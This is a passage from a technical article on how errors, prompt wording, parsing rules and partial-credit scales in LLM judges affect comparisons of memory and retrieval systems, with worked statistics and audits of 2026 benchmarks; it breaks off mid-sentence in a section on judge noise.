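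With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, the multiplier is 0.85. Methods with true accuracies of 60% and 50% would score 56.0% and 47.5%, so a real gap of 10 points shrinks to 8.5. The order stays the same, but detecting the smaller gap with the same confidence takes roughly 1 / 0.85², or 1.4, times as many questions.

#### When error rates differ between methods

A judge can make two equally accurate methods score differently if its error rates differ between them. Suppose both methods are right 60% of the time, and the judge accepts 5% of the wrong answers from each (a specificity of 0.95). It accepts 95% of the first method's correct answers but only 85% of the second's, perhaps because the second writes "last week" instead of giving dates. The methods then score 59% and 53%, and the judge's errors cause the whole six-point gap.

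Grading errors can also reverse the ranking of two systems, as they did in the LoCoMo audit by Yu and colleagues. NanoMemory, a memory system that filters past conversations before answering, scored 0.68 with the judge. A simpler method that retrieves 50 messages without filtering them scored 0.66. The judge had wrongly rejected 13 of NanoMemory's correct answers and 25 of the simpler method's. After corrections, NanoMemory scored 0.72 and the simpler method 0.74.

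The judge's sensitivity, estimated from the published scores and error counts, was about 94% for NanoMemory, 89% for the simpler method and only 80% for another system, LightMem. Specificity was close to 100% throughout. The overall agreement of 92.2% is therefore an average across methods that the judge treated very differently.

Specificity matters more on very hard benchmarks, because most responses are wrong and the judge could mistakenly give credit to any of them. Suppose a method is right on 5% of questions and the judge, as in the first example, accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. The expected score is 0.90 × 5% + 0.05 × 95% = 9.25%, and more than half of that comes from wrong answers. A second method with the same accuracy but more plausible-sounding mistakes could easily score higher.

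#### Errors with three labels

With three labels, the size of the distortion depends on which answers improve. In the invented table, the judge's average score is 0.94 for responses that the person labelled yes, 0.55 for those labelled partial and 0.09 for those labelled no. Suppose a method improves on 10 of 100 questions and the judge keeps making errors at these rates:

| Change on 10 questions | Real gain | Gain in the judge's score |
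|---|---|---|
| No to yes | 10 points | 8.5 points |
| No to partial | 5 points | 4.6 points |
| Partial to yes | 5 points | 3.9 points |

This judge underrates a method more when it completes partial answers than when it produces something useful where there was previously nothing. Another judge could do the opposite. A team can check its own judge by calculating the three averages from its own human labels.

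#### Correcting the scores

If a team knows a binary judge's error rates, it can rearrange the first formula to estimate a method's true accuracy:

*p* = (score + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For a score of 56%, a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, this gives (0.56 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 60%, the true accuracy in the earlier example.

In practice, the error rates are uncertain. If the judge accepts 90 of 100 responses that people marked correct, the margin of error on its sensitivity is about six percentage points either way. The corrected accuracy could then be anywhere from 56% to 65%, even if the specificity and the score were exact. That range is wider than many differences between methods, so a correction based on a small sample may add more error than it removes.

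A human check is more useful for comparing methods if it includes responses from every method, both those the judge accepted and those it rejected. The human graders shouldn't know which method produced a response or what the judge decided. If the judge rejects noticeably more correct answers from one method than from another, it is safer to fix the judge's instructions and regrade everything than to adjust the scores.

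## What must be fixed about the judge before methods are compared?

A fair comparison requires correcting the faults in the judge's prompt first, then using the same prompt for every method.

Suppose two methods each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, but the judge wrongly labels short correct answers "partial", which earns half credit. The first method gives 40 short correct answers, so it scores 20 + 40 × 0.5 = 40%. The second gives only four, so it scores 56 + 4 × 0.5 = 58%. The judge used the same prompt for both methods, but the prompt's flaw lowered the first method's score by 20 points and the second's by only two.

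If the team corrects the prompt only after scoring the first method, the scores are 40% and 60%, and the false gap grows from 18 points to 20. Both methods must be scored with the corrected prompt to get the right result, 60% each. A team should therefore store every response, so that rescoring requires only new judge calls and not new runs of the methods.

Fixing the judge before comparing methods also protects against bias. A team that edits the judge's prompt after seeing the scores may keep only the edits that help its own method, even if nobody intends to cheat.

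### Faults that researchers found in their own scoring

Early versions of the LLM judge in *SocialMemBench* (Owolabi, 2026) consistently marked down answers that were correct but terse. The benchmark tested memory systems on 1,031 questions about group chats, and GPT-4o-mini scored the open-ended answers from 0 to 1. To correct this bias, Owolabi added a rule that a concise correct answer scores the same as a wordy one. The rubric also caps an answer at 0.3 if it attributes a fact to the wrong person and gives 0 to a reply that there isn't enough information.

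Some faults are in the judging code and don't show up in the published prompt. *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared six memory systems with plain retrieval from the conversation history, partly on BEAM, the long-conversation benchmark that grades answers fact by fact. The judge prompt in BEAM's paper includes the user's question, but the released code left it out. The prompt requires a score of 0 for any response that doesn't address the question, and a judge can't check that reliably without seeing the question.

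Zhou and colleagues put the question back and made two more changes. They clarified that "the conversation contains no such information" counts as addressing the question but earns credit only if the criterion is about that absence. They also changed how the judge matches events in event-ordering questions. The released code compares each response line with each reference event separately and accepts the first match, while their version shows the judge both full lists and asks for a one-to-one matching. They used the corrected set-up for every system and baseline in their BEAM experiments.

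The rule that turns verdicts into a score can be wrong too. In *Wontopos Tablet 2*, a company's report on its own memory product, Kim (2026) describes making this mistake on a larger version of BEAM. The benchmark uses rank correlation to score questions about the order of events, but Kim initially averaged the judge's marks for them, as for the other questions. This raised the overall score by about four points. These questions make up 70 of the 700, so the wrong rule must have raised their average by about 40 points. Under the correct rule, their average is 23.6%.

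The two BEAM set-ups still differ after these corrections. Zhou and colleagues multiply the rank correlation by an F1 score for the matched events, which lowers the score of a response that leaves events out. Kim uses the rank correlation alone. Two papers can therefore report different "BEAM scores" for the same response.

### How much does the wording matter?

A judge can give different verdicts when the same question is worded differently. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) measured this with 880 items and 25 judges. In one pair of prompts, the first asked whether a statement was "factually correct" and the second whether it was "accurate", both with a yes or no answer.

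Judges sometimes disagree with themselves even when nothing changes, so the researchers gave each judge both wordings twice. They then subtracted the judge's agreement with itself on an identical prompt from its agreement across the two wordings. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, repeated its own ratings of how well a summary held together 99.8% of the time, but gave the same rating under both wordings only 79.2% of the time. The difference, 20.6 percentage points, is the cost of rewording. These were the average costs across judges:

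| Task | Possible verdicts | Agreement lost through rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence of a summary | 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Factual accuracy of a statement | Yes or no | 5.7 points |
| Better of two responses | A or B | 4.5 points |
| More relevant of two passages | A or B | 3.4 points |

These averages exclude judges that repeated their own verdicts on a task less than 90% of the time. Such judges' agreement is already lower, so a change in wording has less room to reduce it, and they can look insensitive to wording when they are just inconsistent.

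The researchers treated two points as the smallest loss that matters in practice. After they accounted for the fact that models from the same company tend to behave alike, only the losses on coherence and factual accuracy were clearly above that threshold.

Much of the coherence result comes from having five possible ratings. Merging ratings of 4 and 5 into "high" and the rest into "low" cut the loss from 18.1 points to 7.4, and most disagreements were between neighbouring ratings. A binary label has one boundary where a small change in wording can move a verdict, a three-level label has two, and a five-point scale has four. The three-level label's sensitivity probably lies between the other two, though JudgeSense didn't test it.

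None of the four tasks gives the judge a gold answer, though providing one might make its verdicts steadier. A drop in agreement also doesn't directly determine how much a method's score changes. If rewording moves 10% of labels from "partial" to "yes", the method gains five points. If half of those changes instead go from "yes" to "partial", the score stays the same.

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad et al., 2026) tested larger changes, with three prompts that differed in both wording and output format. Twelve judges chose the better of two responses, or called a tie, on five criteria in seven languages. The researchers compared the verdicts with human preferences using macro-F1 on a scale of 0 to 100. Again, there were no gold answers.

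The strongest judges were the least sensitive to the prompt overall. Average macro-F1 varied by less than one point across the three prompts for Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude-Sonnet-4, but by 8.4 points for the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. Strong judges could still vary more within a single language. In English, for example, GPT-5 scored 36.7 with one prompt and 41.6 with another. The best judge also depended on the prompt, and the same judge came first under all three prompts in only 4 of the 35 combinations of language and criterion.

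Some of the largest changes came from output the program couldn't read. In English, Phi-4-mini's macro-F1 fell from 38.4 with one prompt to 17.5 with another, while its share of readable verdicts fell from 99.0% to 52.3%. Because Mikhailov and colleagues count an unreadable verdict as an error, much of this drop probably reflects a failure to follow the output format rather than worse judgement. Before comparing the accuracy of two prompts, a team should check how many readable verdicts each one produces.

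### Can a different prompt change which method wins?

In *Anatomy of Agentic Memory*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran six memory systems on the LoCoMo conversation benchmark. They scored the answers with token F1 and with GPT-4o-mini as a judge, using three different judge prompts. The prompts came from the papers on three of the systems, MAGMA, Nemori and SimpleMem. MAGMA's prompt gives partial credit on a scale from 0 to 1, while the other two accept or reject the whole answer.

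| Memory system | Token F1 | MAGMA's prompt | Nemori's prompt | SimpleMem's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGMA | 0.467 | 0.670 | 0.741 | 0.665 |
| Nemori | 0.502 | 0.602 | 0.781 | 0.649 |
| MemoryOS | 0.413 | 0.553 | 0.589 | 0.552 |
| A-Mem | 0.116 | 0.480 | 0.512 | 0.482 |
| SimpleMem | 0.268 | 0.294 | 0.298 | 0.289 |
| MemSkill | 0.082 | 0.221 | 0.220 | 0.127 |

The winner depended on which of the three judge prompts was used. MAGMA led Nemori by 6.8 points under its own prompt and by 1.6 under SimpleMem's, but trailed by 4.0 under Nemori's. Jiang and colleagues describe the ranking as highly consistent, but only third to sixth place stayed the same under all three prompts.

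Nemori's prompt, the most generous of the three, has the judge accept answers that convey "the same meaning or topic" as the gold answer. Replacing MAGMA's prompt with Nemori's raised Nemori's score by 17.9 points but MAGMA's by only 7.1. Nemori may have gained more because it gave more incomplete answers, which earn part of a point under MAGMA's prompt and a full point under Nemori's.

Three of the researchers also developed MAGMA, so its lead under its own prompt deserves some caution. However, SimpleMem scored slightly lower with its own prompt than with either of the others, so a system doesn't always do best with its own.

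The table also shows that using different judge prompts can exaggerate the gap between systems. If each system's developers had reported only the score from their own prompt, Nemori would appear to lead MAGMA by 11.1 points (0.781 against 0.670). When both systems are scored with the same prompt, Nemori's lead is at most 4.0 points for any of the three prompts.

Changing the judge prompt reversed only the order of the top two methods. All three prompts put A-Mem ahead of SimpleMem by at least 18 points. Switching to token F1 reversed that large gap, putting SimpleMem well above A-Mem.

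### What a frozen judge includes

A frozen judge is one whose model version, prompt, settings and parsing rules are set before the comparison and stay the same for every method. Changing any of these can change the scores.

- **Model version.** A provider can update the model behind a general name, so the record should include the dated version. Owolabi, for example, gives one for the answering model (gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18) but lists the judge only as GPT-4o-mini.
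- **Prompt.** This means the complete text that the judge receives, including the question, gold answer and response in their final order. The missing question in BEAM's code would have been easy to spot in a printout of one finished prompt. Asking the judge to explain itself is also a change of prompt. In PRIMEAPE, asking for reasons raised macro-F1 by 1.4 points when the judge assessed all five criteria together, but lowered it by 1.5 when it assessed them one at a time.
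- **Settings.** Zhou and colleagues publish theirs: a temperature of 0 (which minimises randomness), a seed of 42 and a limit of 1,024 output tokens. The output limit matters because a judge that explains itself first may run out of space before it reaches a verdict.
- **Parsing and scoring rules.** In PRIMEAPE, only 76.9% of outputs followed the requested format exactly, but a more flexible parser recovered 90.5% of the expected verdicts. The rules also cover the value of each label and any special formula for certain question types.

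How the judge is accessed can also affect its consistency. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 through a direct connection and through agent software that sent items in batches of 50 and gave no control over temperature. On the coherence task, the judge repeated its ratings 99.8% of the time through the direct connection but only 68.4% of the time through the agent software.

Freezing a judge doesn't guarantee identical verdicts. Even at a temperature of 0, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Flash repeated their own coherence ratings only 67% of the time. A team can measure how often its judge's verdicts change by grading a few hundred responses twice. If many change, it can choose a more consistent judge or grade every response several times and average the results.

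Changing a benchmark's official judge prompt breaks comparability with earlier papers, but keeping it preserves any faults. The pre-registered MemStrata comparison used BEAM's official prompt unchanged. Kim also kept the default judge model in BEAM's code, because picking another would mean "choosing a judge after seeing scores". This is a good reason not to change a judge late, but it doesn't justify keeping a known fault. A team that finds a fault can score all its stored responses with both the official and the corrected judge and report both results. It should compare the corrected scores only with other scores from the corrected judge.

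### Unreadable verdicts

Sometimes the program can't find a verdict in the judge's output because the judge refused to answer, reached its length limit or wrote something like "mostly correct" when the permitted labels were yes, partial and no. *OmniMemBench* leaves these cases out of the average. DyadMem falls back on token F1 and gives 0.5 to responses in a middle band. A third option is to score these cases as zero.

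The treatment of unreadable judge verdicts can change which method ranks higher. Consider an invented example with 100 verdicts per method, where a yes earns one point and a partial earns half a point. Method 1 has 50 yes labels, 10 partial and 40 no, so it scores 55.0%. Method 2 has 48 yes labels, 10 partial, 32 no and 10 unreadable verdicts, which gives it 53 points. It scores 53.0% if unreadable verdicts count as no, and 58.9% if they are excluded.

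| Treatment of the 10 unreadable verdicts | Method 2's score | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 53 / 90 = 58.9% | Method 2 |
| Count them as zero | 53 / 100 = 53.0% | Method 1 |
| Fall back on token F1, with six in the middle band and four below it | 56 / 100 = 56.0% | Method 2 |
| Grade them again and find one yes, one partial and eight no | 54.5 / 100 = 54.5% | Method 1 |

Leaving out ungraded answers assumes the method would have done as well on them as on the rest. That is often doubtful, because long, confused or unusual responses may be harder to grade and more likely to be wrong. Counting them as zero penalises the method for the judge's failure. Kim gives this reason for leaving out one ungraded answer in each of three runs of 500 questions, and notes that doing so favours the company by 0.2 points.

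The token F1 fallback brings back the problem the judge was meant to solve. With a middle band from 0.4 to 0.6, for instance, the complete paraphrase A and the wrong answer C from the migration example would both get half a point, and the incomplete answer B would get nothing.

Grading the cases again is usually best. The team can send the same prompt a second time, then pass anything still unreadable to a person who doesn't know which method produced the response. Refusals need a separate count because repeating the request may not help. In JudgeSense, one Claude Sonnet judge refused 24.7% of its relevance comparisons and gave malformed output on another 22.4%. A better parser might recover verdicts from some of the malformed replies, but not from the refusals.

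If some verdicts remain unreadable, the team can calculate the lowest and highest possible scores by counting them all as "no" and then all as "yes". For method 2, that range is 53% to 63%. Method 1's score of 55% falls inside it, so the team can't tell from the readable verdicts alone which method is better.

Failures can also happen before a response reaches the judge. In two of Kim's runs, the answering model hit a usage limit and returned the provider's limit message for all 500 questions. The messages passed a check for blank answers because they contained text. Because error messages like these are not answers, the team should rerun those questions before grading starts.

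### A procedure, in order

1. **Label a development sample by hand.** Two people independently label perhaps 100 to 200 responses as yes, partial or no. The sample should include every method or type of method, with short answers, long answers and plenty of incomplete ones. The labellers shouldn't see the judge's verdicts.

2. **Settle the boundary cases.** The team compares the labels with each other and with the judge's, and writes a rule for each recurring disagreement, such as how to label an answer with one wrong date. The people and the judge then use the same rules.

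3. **Test the judge on fresh labels.** A prompt will naturally do well on the examples that shaped it, so the test needs new responses, preferably to new questions. If the result leads to more edits, the next test needs another new set. The sample also has to be large enough. Owolabi's blinded check of 50 answers found a kappa of 0.66, but the 95% interval ran from 0.43 to 0.86. The check also converted the judge's scores to correct or incorrect, with 0.7 as the cut-off, so it couldn't show whether the partial scores were accurate.

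4. **Freeze the judge.** The team saves the model version, full prompt, settings, parser and scoring rules with a date. It also decides how to treat unreadable verdicts and how much a partial answer is worth.

5. **Hide the method names.** The judge should see only what it needs to grade the answer. A program can replace each method's name with a random code and shuffle the responses, so that an outage or a change at the provider doesn't affect only one method. It should also remove labels such as "Answer from MemoryOS".

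6. **Score every method.** This includes the simple baselines and any earlier results that the team wants to compare. The team keeps the judge's full replies, so it can correct a parsing error without paying for new verdicts. If it has to change the prompt or the judge model, it rescores everything.

7. **Rescore a sample with a second judge.** A model from another developer grades the same random set of questions for every method. If the gap between two methods shrinks or reverses, people should check the responses on which the judges disagree. Agreement between judges is weaker evidence than it looks. In PRIMEAPE, the best five judges agreed more with each other (an average kappa of 0.46) than with people (0.28). When one of the five was wrong, at least one of the others was wrong on the same comparison 69% of the time. People should therefore also check some of the cases on which both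 judges agree.

8. **Publish the prompt and labels.** The release should include the responses, the gold answers, every verdict, the human labels and the scoring code. Other researchers can then find faults like the missing question in BEAM's code and rescore the same responses with a corrected judge.

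## Does partial credit separate methods better than a binary verdict?

Partial credit can make it easier to detect a real difference between two methods, but the improvement over a binary judge is often modest, and half marks sometimes hide a difference that a binary verdict would show. When exact-match scores are near zero, most of the improvement over them comes from using a judge at all.

### Measuring score resolution

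A large gap between two scores can still be hard to tell from noise. Score resolution therefore compares the gap with its standard error, which is how much the gap would typically vary if the benchmark had used a different sample of similar questions:

z = (score 1 − score 2) / standard error of the gap

By convention, a gap is statistically significant if *z* is above 1.96 or below −1.96. Two equally good methods would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time.

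Suppose two methods each answer 200 questions. Method 1 gets 40% yes, 30% partial and 30% no, and method 2 gets 30%, 30% and 40%. With half credit for partial answers, they score 0.55 and 0.45. If *Y* and *P* are the shares of yes and partial labels, the variance of a method's item scores is:

variance = *Y* + *P*/4 − (*Y* + *P*/2)²

The variance is 0.40 + 0.075 − 0.3025 = 0.1725 for method 1 and the same for method 2. If we treat the two sets of answers as unrelated, the standard error of the gap is √((0.1725 + 0.1725) / 200) = 0.042, so *z* is about 2.4.

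The next table compares partial-credit scoring with a judge that accepts only full answers and with a substring scorer. The substring scorer finds two matches for method 1 and one for method 2.

| Scorer | Method 1 | Method 2 | Gap | Standard error | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-level label | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.042 | 2.4 |
| Yes only | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.047 | 2.1 |
| Substring match | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.6 |

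The substring scorer would need about 2,600 questions, 13 times as many as in this example, to reach the binary judge's *z* of 2.1. The binary judge would need about 260 to reach the three-level judge's 2.4. Here, moving scores away from zero helps far more than adding the middle label.

*Benchmark²* (Qian, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes another measure of how well a benchmark separates models. It is the standard deviation of the models' scores divided by their mean, multiplied by the square root of the share of model pairs that are more than two points apart. In the example, this gives 0.14 for the yes-only scores and 0.10 for the three-level scores. The yes-only scorer looks better only because its average is lower. The result would also be the same with 20 questions as with 2,000, so the measure can't show whether a gap is larger than the noise.

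### When half marks hide a difference

A three-level score with half credit is the average of two binary scores. One is strict and counts only yes labels, and the other is lenient and counts both yes and partial:

*Y* + *P*/2 = ½ × [*Y* + (*Y* + *P*)]

The gap between two methods is likewise the average of the strict gap and the lenient gap. In the first example, method 1 leads by ten points on both. Averaging keeps the ten-point lead and reduces the noise, so *z* rises from 2.1 to 2.4.

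If the two gaps differ, averaging can reduce the resolution. These invented cases all have 200 questions per method and treat the answers as unrelated:

| Method 1: yes / partial / no | Method 2: yes / partial / no | z, yes only | z, half credit | z, yes or partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 / 30 / 30% | 30 / 30 / 40% | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| 40 / 30 / 30% | 30 / 40 / 30% | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| 40 / 20 / 40% | 30 / 40 / 30% | 2.1 | 0.0 | −2.1 |
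| 4 / 40 / 56% | 2 / 25 / 73% | 1.2 | 3.5 | 3.6 |

In the second row, the two methods fail equally often, but method 1's share of complete answers is ten points higher. Giving half credit for partial answers cuts that lead to five points, and the difference is no longer significant.

In the third row, both methods score 0.50 because their ranking flips at a partial-credit weight of 0.5. More questions wouldn't separate them, because the expected gap is zero. A team that needs complete answers would miss a ten-point difference if it looked only at the three-level score.

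Partial credit is most useful in the last row. Full answers are so rare there that the strict judge also has a floor effect, and the methods differ mostly in how often they get at least part of the answer right. However, a lenient binary judge does just as well here. The scorer needs to give some credit for incomplete answers, but that doesn't necessarily require three levels.

### Comparing methods on the same questions

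Methods on one benchmark normally answer the same questions, and some questions are hard for all of them. The calculations so far counted this shared difficulty as noise. A paired comparison removes it by subtracting one method's score from the other's on each question and working with the differences:

z = average difference / (standard deviation of the differences / √N)

The label totals aren't enough for this calculation, because it depends on which questions the methods answered differently. Two arrangements fit the totals in the first example:

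| How method 1 differs from method 2 on 200 questions | z, yes only | z, half credit |
|---|---|---|
| One level higher on 50 (25 no to partial, 25 partial to yes), one level lower on 10 (5 of each) | 3.8 | 5.5 |
| Yes instead of no on 30, no instead of yes on 10 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

Both arrangements give a clearer result than the unpaired *z* of 2.4. In the first, the strict judge misses the 30 differences between "no" and "partial", so it would need more than twice as many questions to separate the methods as clearly as the three-level score does. In the second, every difference is between the lowest and highest labels, so partial credit adds nothing.

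Even a paired test would not find a significant difference between the substring scores. One method has two matches and the other has one, so they differ on at most three of the 200 questions. Even if all three favoured the same method, an exact two-sided test would give a *p*-value of 0.25.

Readers can do the paired calculation themselves only if a team publishes its labels for each question.

### Evidence from real responses

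No published study seems to report both substring scores and three-level judge scores for the same responses from several methods. The closest studies use a different string metric or a different number of levels.

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) describes a suitable design. A judge scores free-form answers 0, 0.5 or 1, and only this score counts towards accuracy. The benchmark keeps the original word-overlap score for comparison.

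*LoraxBench* (2025), a set of tests in 20 Indonesian languages, compares substring match with a judge that rates answers from 1 to 5. The two scorers gave similar trends across models and languages. The paper divides each rating by 5, so even the lowest rating earns 0.2. This makes both the gaps and the standard error a fifth smaller than on a scale that starts at 0, so the resolution is unchanged. For the same reason, the narrower gaps in ResearchRubrics didn't settle whether partial credit separates methods better.

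A binary judge can be a large improvement over string matching. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) scored 171,228 answers with both exact match and a binary judge. The judge accepted every exact match, plus another 32.0% of the answers. When the models received more passages and the passages were diverse, the judged score rose while exact match fell. The paper attributes the fall to longer answers, so relying on exact match would have led to the wrong conclusion about whether extra passages help.

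Switching to a judge doesn't always widen the gaps between scores. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) studied how much worse retrieval systems perform in conversations with several turns. It rescored stored answers from three models on five datasets, replacing token F1 with a binary judge. In one of its two set-ups, this shrank the average drop in performance from 4.1 points to 3.8. Token F1 scores were not near zero to begin with, so a judge had less to add. Similarly, in RENDER, a judge gave higher scores than substring matching but kept the conditions in the same order.

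#### The long-document study

*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* compares token F1 with a judge that gives 0, 0.5 or 1. Each question is about one research paper, identified by an author's name or a few words from the title. In the long-context condition, the model receives that paper and ten others. In two retrieval conditions, it receives only the three paragraphs that best match the question, either as a plain list or arranged under the titles and abstracts of their papers.

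The judge, GPT-5, compares each response with all the human annotators' gold answers. It gives 0.5 to an answer with only some of the required information. Five commercial models answered 50 questions, 38 of which had an answer in the paper.

The paper's tables show exceptions to both earlier findings, that the order of conditions stayed the same and that long-context reading had a wider lead on answerable questions. Over all 50 questions, the order changed for three of the five models. With GPT-5.5, reading the full papers came last under token F1 and first under the judge. On the 38 answerable questions, the order changed only for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

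The lead of long-context reading on those questions grew for four of the five models. The table gives the lead over the better of the two retrieval conditions under each scorer:

| Model | Lead under token F1 | Lead under the judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.079 | 0.052 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.025 | 0.132 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.071 | 0.131 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.015 | 0.079 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.049 | 0.119 |

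On average, the lead grew from 0.04 to 0.10, but the largest lead, 0.132, is only five marks out of 38. If few of the marks were halves, its standard error would be about 0.11 without pairing, which gives a *z* of 1.2. Pairing might raise *z*, but these results are too noisy to rank the conditions for any one model.

A larger test used three open-weight models and 150 answerable questions. Under the same judge, long-context reading led by 0.16, 0.24 and 0.07. The first two leads would be statistically significant even in an unpaired test.

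The study can't isolate the effect of the judge's middle label, 0.5, because it compares the judge with token F1, which also gives partial credit. The two scores also differ in that token F1 is based on words and the judge's score on meaning. Counting the 0.5 marks as 0, then as 1, would show whether the leads become clearer or less clear without the middle label.

#### What happens when the partial labels are wrong

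*Fortunate Recall* gives a practical example of how the middle label can affect a comparison. After a small audit suggested that its judge overused "partial", the paper had another model regrade all 748 partial verdicts for six memory systems. The regrading moved some of them to "correct":

| System | Correct before regrading | Correct after regrading |
|---|---|---|
| FR-Bank | 31.2% | 36.2% |
| Mem0-mini | 27.3% | 34.3% |
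| FR-Graphiti | 22.9% | 28.1% |
| Memory-R1 | 19.6% | 24.8% |
| A-MEM | 18.8% | 24.8% |
| Mem0 | 18.6% | 25.2% |

FR-Bank's lead over Mem0 shrank from 12.6 points to 11.0, and its lead over Mem0-mini shrank from 3.9 to 1.9. The top three systems kept their places, but Mem0 moved from last to fourth, even though the paper describes the ranking as unchanged. The bottom three systems were less than half a point apart.

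The corrected figures are uncertain as well. The regrading model and the panel from the first audit checked the same 24 partial verdicts. The panel changed 19 of them and the regrading model changed 11. Partial credit can't reliably separate systems two points apart when graders disagree this much about when to give it.

### Does a middle grade carry useful information?

In *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, Cole (2026) makes a theoretical case for keeping at least three grades. The paper covers judges whose verdicts serve as rewards for training a model. Cole assumes the judge has a hidden numerical score for each response and reports only which side of a cutoff the score is on.

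Suppose the pass mark is 70 and two responses have hidden scores of 80 and 40. If training moves every score 50% further from the pass mark, they become 85 and 25. A binary judge still reports one pass and one fail. Adding a second mark at 30 reveals the change, because the weaker response drops from "partial" to "no". Cole proves that if the hidden scores follow a normal distribution and both marks stay fixed, three grades are enough to detect any such uniform stretching.

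To test this, Cole trained a small language model on mathematics and science problems and had another model judge its answers on seven criteria. Cole then constructed 14 stretches, one for each criterion in each subject. All 14 changed the three-grade results but left the binary results unchanged. With 1,024 responses and a stretch factor of 1.5, a statistical test given both score distributions would detect each change at least 96.5% of the time.

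This implies that two methods with the same number of full-credit answers may differ in the quality of their failed answers, and that a middle grade can show the difference. But the experiment altered hidden scores in a model of the judge. It didn't compare methods or check the judge's grades against people's. The model of how scores change during training fitted the mathematics and science data only approximately. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, its predictions were worse than assuming no change.

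Extra grades also fail to detect some false improvements. If a change in style makes the judge more favorable on every criterion in the same pattern as a real improvement would, the two produce identical grades. Cole constructed a case where two versions of a model had the same grades even though their implied accuracy differed by 18 points.

#### Graded credit without a judge

Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, tested graded credit on tasks with a measurable result, such as the speed of a program or a score in a programming contest. The grades came from the measurements, so judge errors did not affect them.

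The same runs were rescored in three ways. The first was pass or fail against a reference, such as the median human contestant. The second gave partial credit up to the reference, and the third also gave extra credit for beating it. Paired tests then sorted the top ten models into tiers. A new tier begins only when a model is significantly worse than the leader of the current one, so more tiers mean better separation.

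| Benchmark | Runs that beat the reference | Tiers, pass or fail | Tiers, partial credit up to the reference | Tiers, extra credit beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 47.8% | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency (speeding up software; seven models) | 36.3% | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| AlgoTune (speeding up algorithms) | 70.6% | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| METR (mostly software tasks) | 3.7% | 3 | 3 | not available |
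| MLE-bench (machine-learning competitions) | 10.8% | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The column for partial credit up to the reference is the closest match to verdicts of yes, partial and no, because a response normally can't score higher than full agreement with the gold answer. This partial credit added a tier on one benchmark, removed one on another and left the number of tiers unchanged on three others.

Five models passed 39 of ALE-Bench's 40 problems, so there were few failures for partial credit to distinguish. A benchmark with long gold answers has the opposite problem under string matching, where scores fall to near zero. Raising ALE-Bench's pass mark to the contest winner's score had the same effect, and 89% of the models released by the end of 2025 then scored zero on every task.

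Using six pass marks per contest split the top ten of the newer models into three tiers, whereas a single mark at the median human score left them in one. This supports using several levels when they cover the range where the methods differ, but it doesn't show that a language model can apply those levels to written answers as consistently as a program can apply them to contest scores.

### Why AgentJudgeBench's correlation of 0.03 is misleading

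Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *AgentJudgeBench*, report that changing from three levels to two almost completely reshuffled a ranking of judges, not methods, with a rank correlation of 0.03 between the two versions. The way the researchers removed the middle level caused much of the change, so the result is not strong evidence that the middle level matters.

The benchmark tests how well six LLM judges grade plans for using software tools. A judge scores each plan 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of four aspects, such as whether the plan includes the right tools. A program also scores the plan against a correct one, and a judge does well if its scores are close to the program's.

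For the binary version, Verma and colleagues changed each 0.5 from the judge to 0 if the program's score was below 0.5, and to 1 otherwise. Because this always matched the program's verdict, every 0.5 counted as correct, and a judge that answered 0.5 to everything would have got a perfect result.

| Judge | Share of 0.5 marks | Agreement, three levels | Agreement, two levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 15.2% | 87.6% | 94.7% |
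| GPT-OSS-120B | 14.0% | 87.5% | 95.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.6% | 85.4% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.2% | 84.8% | 96.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% | 84.0% | 97.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 12.2% | 81.7% | 90.0% |

GPT-5.4 and GPT-OSS-20B used 0.5 most often and rose to the top two places. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that the conversion inflated these judges' results. They still conclude that the 0.5 marks contain information about the judges' uncertainty and recommend keeping three levels. The experiment can't establish this, because the program, not the judge, set the direction of each converted mark.

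A fair test would convert every 0.5 to 0 or 1 by the same rule, without looking at the correct result. For a comparison of methods, this is the same as the earlier check, which scores all partial answers first as 0 and then as 1.

Verma and colleagues found that most disagreements between judges involved the middle score, 0.5. At least one judge gave a 0.5 in 94.7% of disagreements for the pair that agreed most, and in 96.8% for the pair that agreed least. Judges rarely split between 0 and 1, so the extra resolution from a middle score depends on the part of the scale where they agree least.

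### How much noise does the judge add?

The *z* values in the worked examples account only for noise from the choice of questions, but another judge might favour a different method. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured the noise from both questions and judges using about 350,000 judgments. Nine LLM judges rated answers from 42 systems (14 models with three prompts each) on a scale from 0 to 5. The questions came from three public benchmarks and a new set that Anand selected for its ability to separate systems.

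With *n* questions and *k* judges, and one run of each judge, the error in comparing systems has this form:

error variance = *A*/*n* + *B*/*k* + *C*/(*n* × *k*)

*A* measures how much the systems' relative strengths vary between questions. *B* measures how much judges differ in which systems they favour. *C* covers the remaining inconsistencies, including random changes between runs. Question difficulty and a judge's general leniency don't appear, because they affect all systems equally and cancel out when the systems share the same questions and judges.

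More questions reduce the first and last terms but not *B*/*k*. A comparison with one judge therefore has a limit on its resolution that no number of questions can remove. The smallest gap it can reliably detect is:

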